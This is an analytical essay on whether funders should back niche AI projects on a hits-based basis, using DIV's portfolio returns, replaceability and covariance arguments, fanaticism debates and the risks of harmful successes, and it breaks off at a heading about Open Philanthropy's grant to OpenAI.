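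*Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) concludes that governments should not condemn a technology programme because many of its projects fail. It also warns that a funder often needs many projects to be fairly confident of a notable success, and that even then the total return remains hard to predict. Suppose one grant in a hundred is a hit and nobody can tell which in advance. A foundation that makes 20 grants has an 18% chance of funding at least one hit. For a 90% chance it needs 230 grants, which would cost $46 million at $200,000 each.

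### Development Innovation Ventures

Michael Kremer, an economist who shared the 2019 Nobel prize, and three co-authors studied the portfolio of Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund meant to benefit the public instead of investors. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) started DIV in October 2010. It made small grants to test new ideas against poverty and larger ones to expand those that worked. According to USAID's *A Decade of Turning Bright Ideas into Global Solutions* (2021), DIV's founders did not expect every grant to succeed and aimed for a social return of 15% on the portfolio as a whole.

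Kremer and colleagues looked at the 43 awards the fund made to 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012. These included voter report cards in India, a hand-washing device in Vietnam and a fertiliser made from bacteria in Ethiopia. Nine of the 41 reached more than a million people each. Kremer (2019) reported in his Nobel lecture that these nine accounted for over 95% of the 56 million people the portfolio had reached directly by the end of 2018. The most widely used quarter of the innovations roughly followed a power law, but that quarter contains only about ten cases, too few to rule out a lognormal distribution.

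In *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, Kremer (2023) calculated that pilot grants of under $100,000 had reached about 8.3 people per dollar, compared with 8.1 for the next tier of awards and 3.3 for the one large award.

Few of the innovations had reliable data on how much they helped each person. The team therefore calculated a lower bound on the return, in four steps:

1. Choose successful innovations with good evidence of their effects.
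2. Multiply the number of people each one reached by the net benefit per person, in dollars.
3. Credit DIV with a share of that benefit equal to its share of the money invested in developing the innovation.
4. Add up these credits and divide by the cost of the whole portfolio, including the failures and the administration.

The calculation counts everything else in the portfolio as zero, so the true ratio is at least as high as the result if the other innovations did no harm on balance.

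Five of the nine large successes had good enough data to estimate their benefits. They were software for community health workers, cheap reading glasses, chlorine dispensers for drinking water, a system for monitoring staff attendance, and stickers that urge minibus passengers in Kenya to speak up about reckless driving. Kremer put DIV's share of their benefits at $281 million by 2019. The whole portfolio had cost $16 million, so each dollar produced at least $17 in benefits.

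The estimate has changed a good deal. Kremer's Nobel lecture gave a ratio of just over five to one, based on four innovations. The team then updated its impact estimates and included a wider range of benefits, according to a think tank's account of the research, the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*. USAID's brochure gives the benefits as $281 million on one page and $154 million on another, with a ratio of 17 on both. Only the larger sum fits that ratio and the cost Kremer reports.

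The reading glasses show how much judgement goes into each figure. In a trial, glasses raised the output of tea pickers by 22%. Kremer's calculation halved this to 11%, applied it to 6.8 million pairs in 43 countries, and credited DIV with 5% of the benefit, or $31.8 million, on a grant of $430,000. According to the forum post *Seeing clearly red teaming GiveWell's glasses research*, GiveWell was more cautious about the same trial and estimated that the pickers' incomes rose by only 3%, mainly because employers in Assam pass on less than half of any gain in productivity. The employers' gain is still a benefit, so the two figures don't directly conflict. The overall result doesn't depend on the glasses, though, since the ratio would still be above 15 without them.

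The treatment of shared credit matters more for replaceability. Crediting each funder in proportion to its money stops several funders from claiming the same benefit, but one of Kremer's slides notes that it "does not get at counterfactual". If DIV's 5% share of the benefit of the glasses was $31.8 million, the whole benefit was about $636 million. DIV's counterfactual impact would have been close to zero if the organisation behind the glasses could have found $430,000 elsewhere, and close to $636 million if the whole effort would have collapsed without DIV. As an estimate of that impact, $31.8 million could therefore be too high or too low.

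The ratio of 17 leaves a large margin for error. The portfolio would have covered its costs even if only 6% of the benefits credited to DIV were counterfactual.

Kremer co-founded the programme, served as its scientific director, and helped to develop some of the innovations it funded, including the chlorine dispensers. He disclosed his role in both the lecture and the slides, where he still described the study as work in progress in December 2023. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but people with a stake in the result chose what to count and how to value it.

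A second fund used the same lower-bound method. The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) compares the benefits of five innovations with the cost of all 38 in its early portfolio, and finds $5 of benefits for every dollar of cost. The fund says that there is "no unique, correct way to allocate credit", and which project counts as the biggest hit depends on the rule for dividing it. One Acre Fund, which supports small farmers, produced the largest total benefit, $710 million, but the Global Innovation Fund took credit for only a tenth of it. A charity that broadcasts radio messages about family planning produced $526 million, and the fund took credit for $343 million, more than half of what it claimed for all five.

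DIV closed in early 2025, after the Trump administration ordered USAID to stop work. Devex's *New fund revives USAID's 'discovery engine' outside of government* reports that this put more than 100 active awards at risk. Former leaders of the programme raised $20 million in emergency money for projects that had lost their grants. In February 2026 they relaunched DIV as an independent non-profit, with Kremer again as scientific director and $48 million raised in total from donors including Coefficient Giving (DIV Fund, *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions*, 2026). It has since opened its first call for applications, according to the Center for Global Development.

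The new fund puts its return at $39 per dollar. On its website, *Testing bright ideas*, it calls this an updated estimate, but the analysis it refers readers to covers only an earlier subset of the grants. The original funder's closure also bears on replaceability, since other donors then funded at least some of its projects, though only after a crisis and with help from the people who had chosen those projects.

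### From money and users to the direction of AI

Impact can be just as heavy-tailed when projects are replaceable. Suppose gross impact follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and every project has a counterfactual share of 0.25, so that its counterfactual impact is a quarter of its gross impact. The top 1% of projects still account for 66% of the total counterfactual impact.

The result changes if bigger successes are easier to replace. If a project has 100 times the gross impact of another but only a tenth of the other's counterfactual share, its counterfactual impact is only ten times as large. If this pattern holds throughout the distribution, the tail index doubles to 2.2 and the share of the top 1% falls from 66% to about 8%. Ngo's suspicion that somebody else would have produced the largest successes anyway would therefore, if correct, weaken the reply more than an equal discount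 on every project.

Kremer's explanation for DIV's high returns partly answers this worry. Private investors pass over ideas that would help many people but earn little, for instance because competitors could easily copy them or because the only customer is a government. Duflo and Kremer (2023) therefore argue that the fund's investments are "truly 'additional'", since the private sector would not have made them, though another donor might have. The argument also applies better to some AI projects than to others. A tool that tells executives how weak their memos are may be just as unprofitable as a chlorine dispenser, but unlike the dispenser, it is something a company with a billion users might add to its existing product.

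Profits and user numbers are also poor measures of how much a project influences the direction of technology. A popular argument checker might have no effect on other AI products, while an obscure one might change how a large company designs its chatbot. Patent citations are a better measure because they count later inventions that build on an earlier one, but an inventor may cite a patent that was only the first of several similar ideas. IESE (2026), a business school, reports that the most extreme technological breakthroughs are not the ones that lead to the largest economic gains. A heavy tail in profits is therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail in influence on direction.

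Scherer and colleagues tested more directly whether early advantages last by looking for path dependence, in which early success makes later success more likely, in the share prices of 53 technology companies. Only six showed a significant continuation of an early rise, and the researchers judged path dependence modest at best. They thought it almost certainly existed for Microsoft, however, because IBM chose its operating system for the first IBM personal computers and a growing stock of software then tied users to it.

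Microsoft is the kind of exception that the reply depends on, but its inclusion in the sample doesn't show that one company in 53 has such an influence. The researchers added it after their initial search missed it, partly because it mattered for this test. Share prices also can't show how different computing would have been if IBM had chosen another system.

None of these studies measured how much small projects changed the direction of AI, so their distributions apply to that kind of influence only by analogy. Elicit provides more direct evidence, since its reach poorly predicted its influence on how the leading companies train their models. But one case cannot establish the shape of a distribution, and even a few dozen grants might not include a hit.

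Influence on direction can still be expected to be very uneven, because it depends on how many later products copy a design, how many people use those products and how long the design lasts. These factors multiply, which is how lognormal distributions arise, and each can vary enormously. The argument checker affects 5,000 people if nobody copies it, but the same design might affect a billion, or 200,000 times as many, if a large company builds it into its chatbot. A funder cannot learn from the record of patents, startups or reading glasses whether that happens once in a hundred grants or once in a hundred thousand.

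## The expected-value argument, premise by premise

A rare success can pay for many failures only if it would not have happened anyway. To see how much depends on this, it helps to separate the chance of a hit from its size and its replaceability. The argument for funding niche AI projects then goes like this:

1. A small share of niche AI projects will have a very large gross impact.
2. A large enough part of that gross impact will be counterfactual.
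3. The average counterfactual impact of these projects, failures included, is therefore worth more than the average grant.
4. A funder should choose the option with the highest expected value, even when nearly all of that value depends on an unlikely success.
5. No other use of the money has a higher expected value.
6. The funder should therefore pay for niche AI projects.

The records of startups, patents and aid projects support the first premise only by analogy. Suppose for now that it is true.

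### Why the average share can mislead

Let V stand for a project's gross impact and C for its counterfactual share, so that its counterfactual impact is V·C. With E for expected value, the expected counterfactual impact is

E[V·C] = E[V]·E[C] + Cov(V, C)

The last term is the covariance of gross impact and counterfactual share. It is positive if higher-impact projects tend to be harder to replace, and negative if they tend to be easier. A funder who multiplies average impact by average share leaves this term out.

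A grant can be worth making even if most of the good would have happened anyway. Suppose a $200,000 project has a 1% chance of becoming a hit worth $1 billion to the world, and otherwise does a few dollars' worth of good. (The example assumes some good even in failure because the counterfactual share of zero impact is undefined.) The expected gross impact is about $10 million. If the counterfactual share is 20% whether the project fails or succeeds, the covariance between the share and the gross impact is zero, and the expected counterfactual impact is $2 million, ten times the cost. With a share of 2%, the expected counterfactual impact would equal the cost.

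Suppose instead that nobody else would have tried the projects that fail, so their share is 90%, but that rivals were close behind the hit, so its share is 1%. The average share is about 89%, far higher than 20%. Yet the expected counterfactual impact is 1% of 1% of $1 billion, or $100,000, half the cost. A foundation that asked each grantee how much of their work would have happened anyway might conclude that its money was very hard to replace, even though its grants had less expected impact than they cost.

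The covariance can also help the funder. If most failures copy existing things but the rare hit is an idea nobody else took seriously, the expected impact is high even though the average share is low.

| Case | Share if the project fails | Share if it is a hit | Average share | Covariance | Expected counterfactual impact | Per dollar granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share for all | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | $2 million | $10 |
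| Rivals close behind the hit | 90% | 1% | 89% | −$8.8 million | $100,000 | $0.50 |
| Hit that others dismissed | 10% | 80% | 11% | +$6.9 million | $8 million | $40 |

In each case, the return depends almost entirely on the share for the hit. The second premise is therefore about how replaceable the hits are, and evidence about the typical project can neither support nor refute it.

### Whether big opportunities attract rivals

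There is an economic reason to expect the unfavourable case. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models researchers who choose which problems to work on and know what each solution would be worth. Because nobody owns an unsolved problem, anyone can try to solve it, and too many researchers race to solve the valuable ones.

Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving one problem is worth $16 million and solving the other is worth $10 million. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either problem, and two working independently on the same one have a 75% chance that at least one of them solves it. If both choose the bigger problem and share the proceeds equally, each can expect $6 million, compared with $5 million from working alone on the smaller problem. But the second researcher raises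 the chance of a solution by only 25 percentage points, which is worth $4 million. The other $2 million comes out of the first researcher's expected reward. Their combined expected value is $12 million if both work on the bigger problem and $13 million if they split up.

The second researcher's counterfactual share is two-thirds, since $4 million of the $6 million is additional. If the bigger problem were worth $160 million, a fifth researcher would still gain by joining. They would collect about $31 million on average but add only $5 million, a share of about 16%. In this model, a larger prize attracts more researchers, each adding less than the one before, but it does not make any given researcher more replaceable.

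*How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy's review of the research, also suggests that scientists seldom make the same discovery independently. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the chance of being beaten to a result over a whole project was about 2.5%. Records of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 give a similar figure, 2.9%. Formal disputes over who invented something first were much rarer, involving about 0.02% of successful US patent applications.

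If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is a constant 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54–67%. Most papers are therefore quite hard to replace, but most also have little impact. Clancy suggests that the annual chance might be 10% for an important idea, an illustrative figure that he did not measure. At that rate, only 12% of such ideas would still be unpublished after 20 years.

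The best measurements come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using only facts that a scientist could have known before starting. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be the subject of a race between teams than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished them more than two months sooner, and their work was about 0.7 standard deviations worse on the database's measures of quality.

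This is good evidence that visible promise attracts competitors, but the effect is modest. If 4 percentage points is a 60% increase, the usual rate must be about 7%, and the rate for promising structures about 11%. Even among promising structures, then, roughly nine in ten faced no race.

The fall in quality means that a replacement that arrives on time may still be worse. Competition seems to cause this fall, since the relationship between promise and poor quality was weaker among publicly funded groups that were assigned to map a wide variety of proteins and cared less about publishing first. Other scientists later made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a whole new experiment, at about $120,000 per structure. A philanthropically funded team that doesn't need to publish first could contribute by working carefully, even in a crowded field.

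The overlap is much greater for the most famous inventions. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia lists as historically important. In 105 of them, more than one person described a workable version or made a serious attempt to build one. In 72, or 38%, more than one person succeeded or came close. Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that almost all had two or more independent inventors at nearly the same time.

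The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as the same invention. Julius Lilienfeld patented something like the transistor in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs tried to patent theirs, but he almost certainly could not have built it with the materials of the day. His case shows that the idea was replaceable, but not that a working transistor was. If we count only inventors who succeeded or nearly succeeded, 118 of the 190 inventions had no known second inventor. Some of these would have had one if the first inventor had failed, since people stop trying to invent something once it is available. On the other hand, no list of inventions can include those that were never made because the only person who might have made them didn't.

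Together, the studies make it likely that the covariance is negative for opportunities whose value is obvious to everyone. They do not suggest a share as low as 1%. If the annual chance of rediscovery is 10%, the average wait for a second discoverer is ten years, which would be a very long lead for an AI tool. But commercial AI probably moves much faster than academic science, and when a dozen companies want the same feature, the wait may be only months.

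### Hits that rivals leave alone

The model of crowded research also provides a partial answer to the replaceability objection. Researchers crowd into problems with a high expected return for their effort, but a problem can be extremely valuable to solve without offering one. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that high value may often come with a low probability of success, and that researchers may instead crowd into easy, incremental improvements. A project with a 1% chance of a $1 billion success might therefore have few rivals. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that grants and prizes should favour research that is less profitable or less likely to work.

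Companies can have little profit motive to build a useful technology even when everyone can see that it will be needed, as Acemoglu (2011) shows in *Diversity and Technological Progress*. Suppose a scientist divides her time between improving a product that people buy now, such as a petrol car, and one they may want later, such as an electric car. An improvement to the petrol car earns money at once, but an improvement to the electric car earns her nothing if somebody improves on it before people want electric cars. If she is certain that somebody will, she spends all her time on petrol cars, although society would have gained from the early electric work because later inventors would have built on it.

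Acemoglu argues that scientists with unusual beliefs, skills or tastes partly correct this neglect, because some of them work on the technology anyway. A philanthropist can play the same part. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found a similar neglect in medicine. Private cancer research is skewed away from long-term projects, such as trials of prevention or early treatment, which take longer than trials of treatments for late-stage cancer.

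AI companies have at least as much reason to expect others to overtake their work. A company that thinks next year's models will outdo any tool it builds today has little incentive to build one whose market opens in three years. But Acemoglu's argument holds only if later inventors build on the early work. If next year's model makes the tool unnecessary, the company and the philanthropist would both have been right to ignore it.

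An idea may also have no rivals because it looks odd or unimportant. Clancy thinks discoveries are fragile when nobody sees their importance until afterwards, because few people are trying to make them. For example, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When Cold War limits on contact with Soviet mathematicians eased, he found that they had done a great deal of work on such problems.

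*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* offers some evidence against this view. Its list includes both inventions that seemed important at the time, such as the miner's safety lamp, and inventions whose importance emerged later, such as electrical induction. The overall rate of multiple invention is still high, though the author concedes that this is weak evidence without separate rates for the two kinds.

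A funder that looks for odd ideas also has to consider why they are odd. Karnofsky warned in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy that a funder with only a superficial understanding of a field will duplicate others' work if it picks what looks exciting. If it picks what others have left alone, it will tend to choose projects that they had good reasons to reject. Oddness may therefore raise the counterfactual share and lower the chance of success, which can still be a good trade. If oddness raises the counterfactual share for a hit from 1% to 50% and cuts the chance of a hit from 1% to 0.1%, the expected counterfactual impact of the $200,000 grant rises from $100,000 to $500,000.

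Coefficient Giving gives the example of an established scientist with an unusual idea. In 2017 it made the first of several large grants to David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. Baker was already a leader in protein design, but he had struggled to get steady funding from traditional sources to combine it with machine learning, which was then unproven in the field. The laboratory went on to build AI tools that are now standard, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. His reputation made success more likely, but it also makes it more plausible that he would eventually have found the money elsewhere.

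Even a hit with many rivals can be hard to replace if the first version sets a standard. Forethought points out that a benchmark, a standard test of some ability, can become a target for developers. A small team's good early test of honesty might therefore influence AI models that the team could never have afforded to train. Rivals could write another test six months later, but developers may keep using the first one to compare new models with old ones. A result that people need by a certain date can also be hard to replace, since a rival's version may come too late to be useful. In both cases, replaceability depends on timing, which a single percentage describes badly.

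### What a few months are worth

When rivals would have produced the same thing later, a project's counterfactual impact is the value of having it sooner. If the result is worth B dollars a year and arrives L years early, the gain is

B × L

Getting a result worth $40 million a year three months early is worth $10 million. If the project has a 1% chance of achieving this, the expected gain is $100,000.

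This is equivalent to the unfavourable case in the table. A result worth $40 million a year for 25 years has a gross impact of $1 billion (with no discount for later years), and three months is 1% of 25 years. The lead would have to be six months to cover a cost of $200,000, and five years to match the favourable case, with its share of 20%. A five-year lead would be remarkable for software that others want to build, so a counterfactual share of 20% is a less harsh discount than it sounds.

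Multiplying the project's lead by the result's eventual annual value assumes that use of the rival's version would have grown at the same rate. Suppose the result takes four years to reach its full value of $40 million a year, rising steadily from nothing. If the rival's version would have grown in the same way but three months later, the gain is still about $10 million. But if the rival is a company that could give the feature to all its users on the first day, the project gains only the value of its own first three months, when hardly anyone is using it. That is about $300,000, so the multiplication exaggerates the project's impact about thirtyfold. A small team with a large rival is usually closer to this second situation.

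A deadline can make the same three months worth far more. Forethought's examples of protective AI tools include screening systems that stop people from ordering the parts of a new pandemic virus. Suppose such a system would prevent $1 billion of harm if it were ready before the first attempt, and none if it came later. The project's three-month lead over its rival then prevents the whole $1 billion if the attempt falls within those months, and otherwise makes no difference.

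A funder who doesn't know when the attempt will come can still estimate the value of the lead. If the attempt is certain to come within five years after the project's system is ready, and is equally likely at any time in that period, it has a 5% chance of falling within a given three months. A three-month lead is then worth $50 million on average, or $200 million per year of lead. If the project has a 1% chance of success, the lead adds $500,000 to the expected value of the grant. Averaged over the possible dates, the value of meeting a deadline grows in proportion to the lead, as an ordinary benefit does, but at a higher rate.

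The 5% could be too low. If the same new generation of AI models makes both the attack and the defence possible, the danger will tend to arrive just as the defence becomes feasible, so a team ready to use the new models at once has a much better chance of being in time. The 5% could also be too high, because a danger everyone can see coming gives governments and large companies a reason to hurry.

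A lasting change of path breaks the product in a different way. Suppose the team's design is worth $40 million a year and the rival's only $30 million, and whichever comes first will stay in use for the next 20 years. The three-month lead brings $10 million as before. Being first then brings a further $10 million a year for 20 years, so the total is $210 million. Extending the lead to six months would add only another $10 million, because three months was already enough to win. If there were just a 10% chance that the first design would stick, the expected gain would still be $30 million, three times the value of the lead alone. (If the first design is the worse one, the same persistence makes the project harmful.)

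A hit can have a large counterfactual impact despite close rivals, provided it meets a deadline or determines which design people use. These conditions are much more specific than the claim that impact is heavy-tailed, and a funder can ask about them before making a grant. For example, a team that expects to be three months ahead should be able to say what will happen in those months.

### Very small probabilities

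The fourth premise is that a funder should follow expected value even when success is unlikely. This is not very controversial in theory when the probability is 1%, but people often find it hard in practice. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, cites experiments in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and in which many thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Funders who are uncomfortable with a 1% chance of a hit may be making the same mistake.

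A large portfolio also makes at least one hit likely, as the example of 230 grants showed, but only if the grants succeed or fail independently. They may not, because a single new product from a large company could make dozens of small tools pointless at once.

If hits come once in 100,000 grants, a portfolio no longer makes a hit likely. A funder could spend $1 billion on 5,000 grants of $200,000 and have only about a 5% chance of a single hit. The counterfactual impact of a hit would have to be worth $20 billion for the funder to break even on average. If it were worth $200 billion, the grants' expected value would be ten times the amount spent, but the funder would still probably waste the whole $1 billion.

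Philosophers disagree about whether to follow expected value when probabilities are tiny. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any modest good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than having the modest good for certain. In one of his examples, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

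Most people find this absurd. Those who want to avoid it usually either ignore probabilities below some threshold, as the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton propose, or put an upper limit on how valuable any outcome can be. Either would weaken the case for hits-based funding in extreme cases. With an upper limit, for example, an outcome that helps a thousand times as many people may be much less than a thousand times as good.

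However, rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ten-year ticket that works with a probability of 99.9%. This seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 such trades, the person has a ticket for an unimaginably long life that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and dies that night.

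Any theory about such choices has one of three awkward implications. If it is reckless, every trade in the series is worth making, which is close to what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. If it is timid, some trade in the series is not worth making, even though it offers a vastly larger prize for a tiny increase in risk. Otherwise, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

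Beckstead and Thomas think all three have drawbacks. One objection to timidity is that it can make a decision depend on remote events that nobody can affect. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, the value of adding happy lives in the future may depend on how many happy lives there have already been, so a donor choosing between two charities might first need to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt. A reckless theory, meanwhile, ranks any chance of an infinite reward above every finite one, and it conflicts with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another.

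The argument from ancient Egypt is still disputed. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examined one version of it and a related argument of Wilkinson's, and raised objections. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replied that the Egypt argument's premises can be defended.

Funders can probably evaluate niche AI projects without settling whether to ignore tiny probabilities. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, says it is hard to find a view that rules out mainstream attempts to protect the long-term future without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He adds that it would be naive to say that reducing extinction risk should come before everything else even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion. The effect of a probability threshold also depends on whether a funder applies it to single grants or to the whole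 portfolio. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 would refuse each of the 5,000 grants in the example, but might accept the portfolio, which has a 5% chance of success.

A more ordinary problem is that nobody can estimate small probabilities well. If the chance of a hit is 0.1% instead of 1%, the favourable case only breaks even. A funder could not easily learn from experience which rate is true. After 100 grants, the chance of having seen no hits is 37% if the rate is 1%, and 90% if it is 0.1%. A run of 100 failures would be some evidence for the lower rate but quite compatible with the higher one. A funder can therefore accept every philosophical assumption in the argument and still not know whether the grants are worth making.

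### Other uses of the money

Even if the estimate is good, a positive expected return is not enough to justify spending $200,000 on the argument checker. A foundation should also compare the grant with the best other use of the money. Coefficient Giving does this by setting a "bar for impact", the lowest expected return at which it will make a grant.

Suppose the best alternative produces b dollars of counterfactual benefit for each dollar spent. A project that costs $200,000 and has a 1% chance of a $1 billion hit is worth funding only if

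1% × $1 billion × C > b × $200,000

where C is the counterfactual share for the hit. This means that C has to be greater than 2% times b. If the result lasts 25 years at a constant value, the lead has to be longer than half a year times b.

| Return on the best alternative, per dollar | Share needed for the hit | Lead time needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | 6 months |
| $3 | 6% | 18 months |
| $10 | 20% | 5 years |
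| $17 | 34% | 8.5 years |

The favourable case described at the start only equals an alternative that returns ten to one. Forethought thinks leads of weeks to perhaps years are achievable, and these might be enough to beat a mediocre alternative. A 1% chance of a $1 billion hit would beat a very good alternative only if the lead mattered for a deadline or caused a lasting change of path. Otherwise, the hit would have to be bigger or more likely.

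The comparison has to use counterfactual returns for both the AI project and the alternative. The AI project's $10 per dollar in the favourable case is a counterfactual figure, but the $17 estimated for Development Innovation Ventures is not. If only a fifth of the fund's benefits were counterfactual, its return would be $3.40. A funder who discounts only the AI project for replaceability will reject too many AI projects, or accept too many if only the alternative is discounted.

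It is also hard to compare dollars of benefit from a better AI tool with lives saved by a malaria programme. Researchers can measure how many people a bed net protects by running a trial, but the $1 billion figure for a hit in AI is at best an informed guess. It can easily be ten times too high, which is enough to move the project from well above the bar to well below it.

Waiting is another alternative. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model of crowded research, competitors solve the best problems too soon, partly because they ignore that a good problem left unsolved now can still be solved later. Forethought likewise suggests leaving some work until AI can do it cheaply.

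Suppose the argument checker would cost $20,000 next year instead of $200,000 now, and nobody else would build one in the meantime. Building it now costs an extra $180,000 and adds one year of a 1% chance at $40 million a year, which has an expected value of $400,000. The return on the extra money is about 2.2 to one, far below a bar of ten to one. By that standard, the foundation should put the $180,000 into something else and build the tool next year, unless there is a reason people need it sooner.

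## Successful projects that do harm

In every example so far, the worst possible outcome was that the foundation's $200,000 achieved nothing. Venture capitalists can usually lose no more than they invest, because shareholders of a limited company aren't liable for more than that, even if the company does great damage to other people. Philanthropists won't have to pay for such damage either, but they have to subtract it from the good their grants do.

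*High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay that recommends venture capital methods to donors, compares searching for good grants to prospecting for gold. A commenter objected that nobody can find a negative amount of gold, but a funder can accidentally make a catastrophe more likely.

A project with a 1% chance of a $1 billion hit and a counterfactual share of 20% has an expected counterfactual impact of $2 million. If it also has a 0.5% chance of doing $1 billion of harm, with the same counterfactual share, the expected harm is $1 million and the project's expected impact falls by half. If the harm is as likely as the hit, the foundation has spent $200,000 on a project with an expected impact of zero.

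A larger portfolio makes a funder more likely to fund at least one hit, but also more likely to fund at least one disaster. With these probabilities, the 230 grants give a 90% chance of at least one hit and a 68% chance of at least one equally large harm.

Kokotajlo and Oprea, in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), argue that the usual reasons to expect a few projects to do enormous good are also reasons to expect a few to do enormous harm. Their argument seems right for steering, because a bad design can spread as far and last as long as a good one.

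Some proposed funding schemes would also copy the investor's protection from losses. In an impact market, backers pay for a project and can later sell the credit for its good results. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* warns that backers would profit if a risky project turned out well and owe nothing for the harm if it turned out badly. They could therefore make money from projects that are harmful on average.

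### How a useful tool can make things worse

Many people who work on AI risk think that faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare for very powerful systems. Forethought replies that some applications are too far from core AI research to speed it up much. An automated negotiation tool, for example, could affect the general pace in only two ways. It might speed progress up by adding to the excitement about AI and attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, and the tool's direct benefits to outweigh it if the funder has chosen well.

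Forethought is less confident about tools that automate research, since progress in automating one field may help automate others. It would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later. The argument checker is fairly safe by this test, but a research assistant such as Elicit needs more thought.

Even a very small effect on when advanced AI arrives can matter. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one more day to prepare for it is worth $1 billion to the world. A tool that does $10 million of good would then do more harm than good if it brought advanced AI forward by 15 minutes, an effect too small to measure. If the funder has no idea whether the tool will speed progress up or slow it down, the expected effect is roughly zero and the direct benefits should decide. But a funder who has some reason to think that the excitement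 will speed progress up more than the lost talent will slow it down should also weigh the expected harm.

A project may also intensify competition between AI companies. If the argument checker attracts users, one company may copy it and the others may rush to catch up, perhaps by cutting short their safety tests. This is especially likely for projects that are meant to be imitated.

A successful project can also draw people into the wrong work. Taking people from other AI work slows general AI progress only if they were contributing to that progress. If the argument checker's popularity leads twenty safety researchers to start software companies, the loss to safety research may be greater than anything the tool achieves.

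Finally, an early tool may keep out a better one. An earlier example compared a team's design worth $40 million a year with a rival's worth $30 million, where the first to arrive would stay in use for 20 years. Suppose instead that the team has the worse design and finishes three months before its rival. Its tool adds $7.5 million of value before the rival would have arrived, then costs the world $10 million a year for 20 years, a net loss of about $190 million. Even if the first design has only a 10% chance of staying in use, the expected loss is $12.5 million. The foundation might not notice the loss, because millions of people would be using the tool it paid for.

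### Sign uncertainty

Sometimes a funder cannot tell whether reaching a goal would be good or bad. Open Philanthropy called this "sign uncertainty" in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, and had encountered it more often in AI governance (the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI) than in technical research. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might ease political conflict by making everyone richer, or might leave too little time to make AI safe.

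In Open Philanthropy's example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so each expected unit costs $25,000. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm doubles this to $50,000. The organisation concluded that hits-based giving can tolerate more harmless failures than harmful ones.

The loss is greater when a funder is close to undecided. Suppose success would have an effect of size M, with a probability q of being good and otherwise equally bad. The expected value of success is

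q·M − (1 − q)·M = (2q − 1)·M

If q is 60%, this is only 0.2M. A funder who could find out the sign first, and go ahead only if it was positive, could expect 0.6M, three times as much. This is a strong argument for research into which goals are worth pursuing, and Open Philanthropy funded such research. It also supported goals it had come to think were good, trained people and paid for advice to governments.

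The inspiring example in its article comes from nuclear security. As the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force whose report helped persuade US senators to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. A sceptic could have doubted that a report would achieve anything, but could hardly have doubted that securing the warheads was a good idea. Steering AI is often harder because a sceptic can doubt both that a project will achieve anything and that its success would do good.

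### Harm that would have happened anyway

Replaceability can reduce the harm a project is responsible for, as well as the benefit it can claim. If a company would have released the same harmful feature three months after the team did, the team is responsible for only three months of harm.

If the good and bad outcomes have the same counterfactual share, the discount shrinks both and cannot turn a harmful project into a good one. The result can change when the shares differ. Take the project with a 1% chance of $1 billion of good and a 0.5% chance of $1 billion of harm:

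| Share for the hit | Share for the harm | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | $2 million | $1 million | +$1 million |
| 20% | 2% | $2 million | $100,000 | +$1.9 million |
| 1% | 20% | $100,000 | $1 million | −$900,000 |

The second row might describe a team whose idea is original but whose worst outcome is a danger that several companies are about to create anyway. In the third row, a dozen companies are racing to build the same useful feature, but only this team's version has a serious flaw. A funder who discounts only the harm, on the grounds that someone else would have caused it, will approve projects like the one in the third row.

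### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

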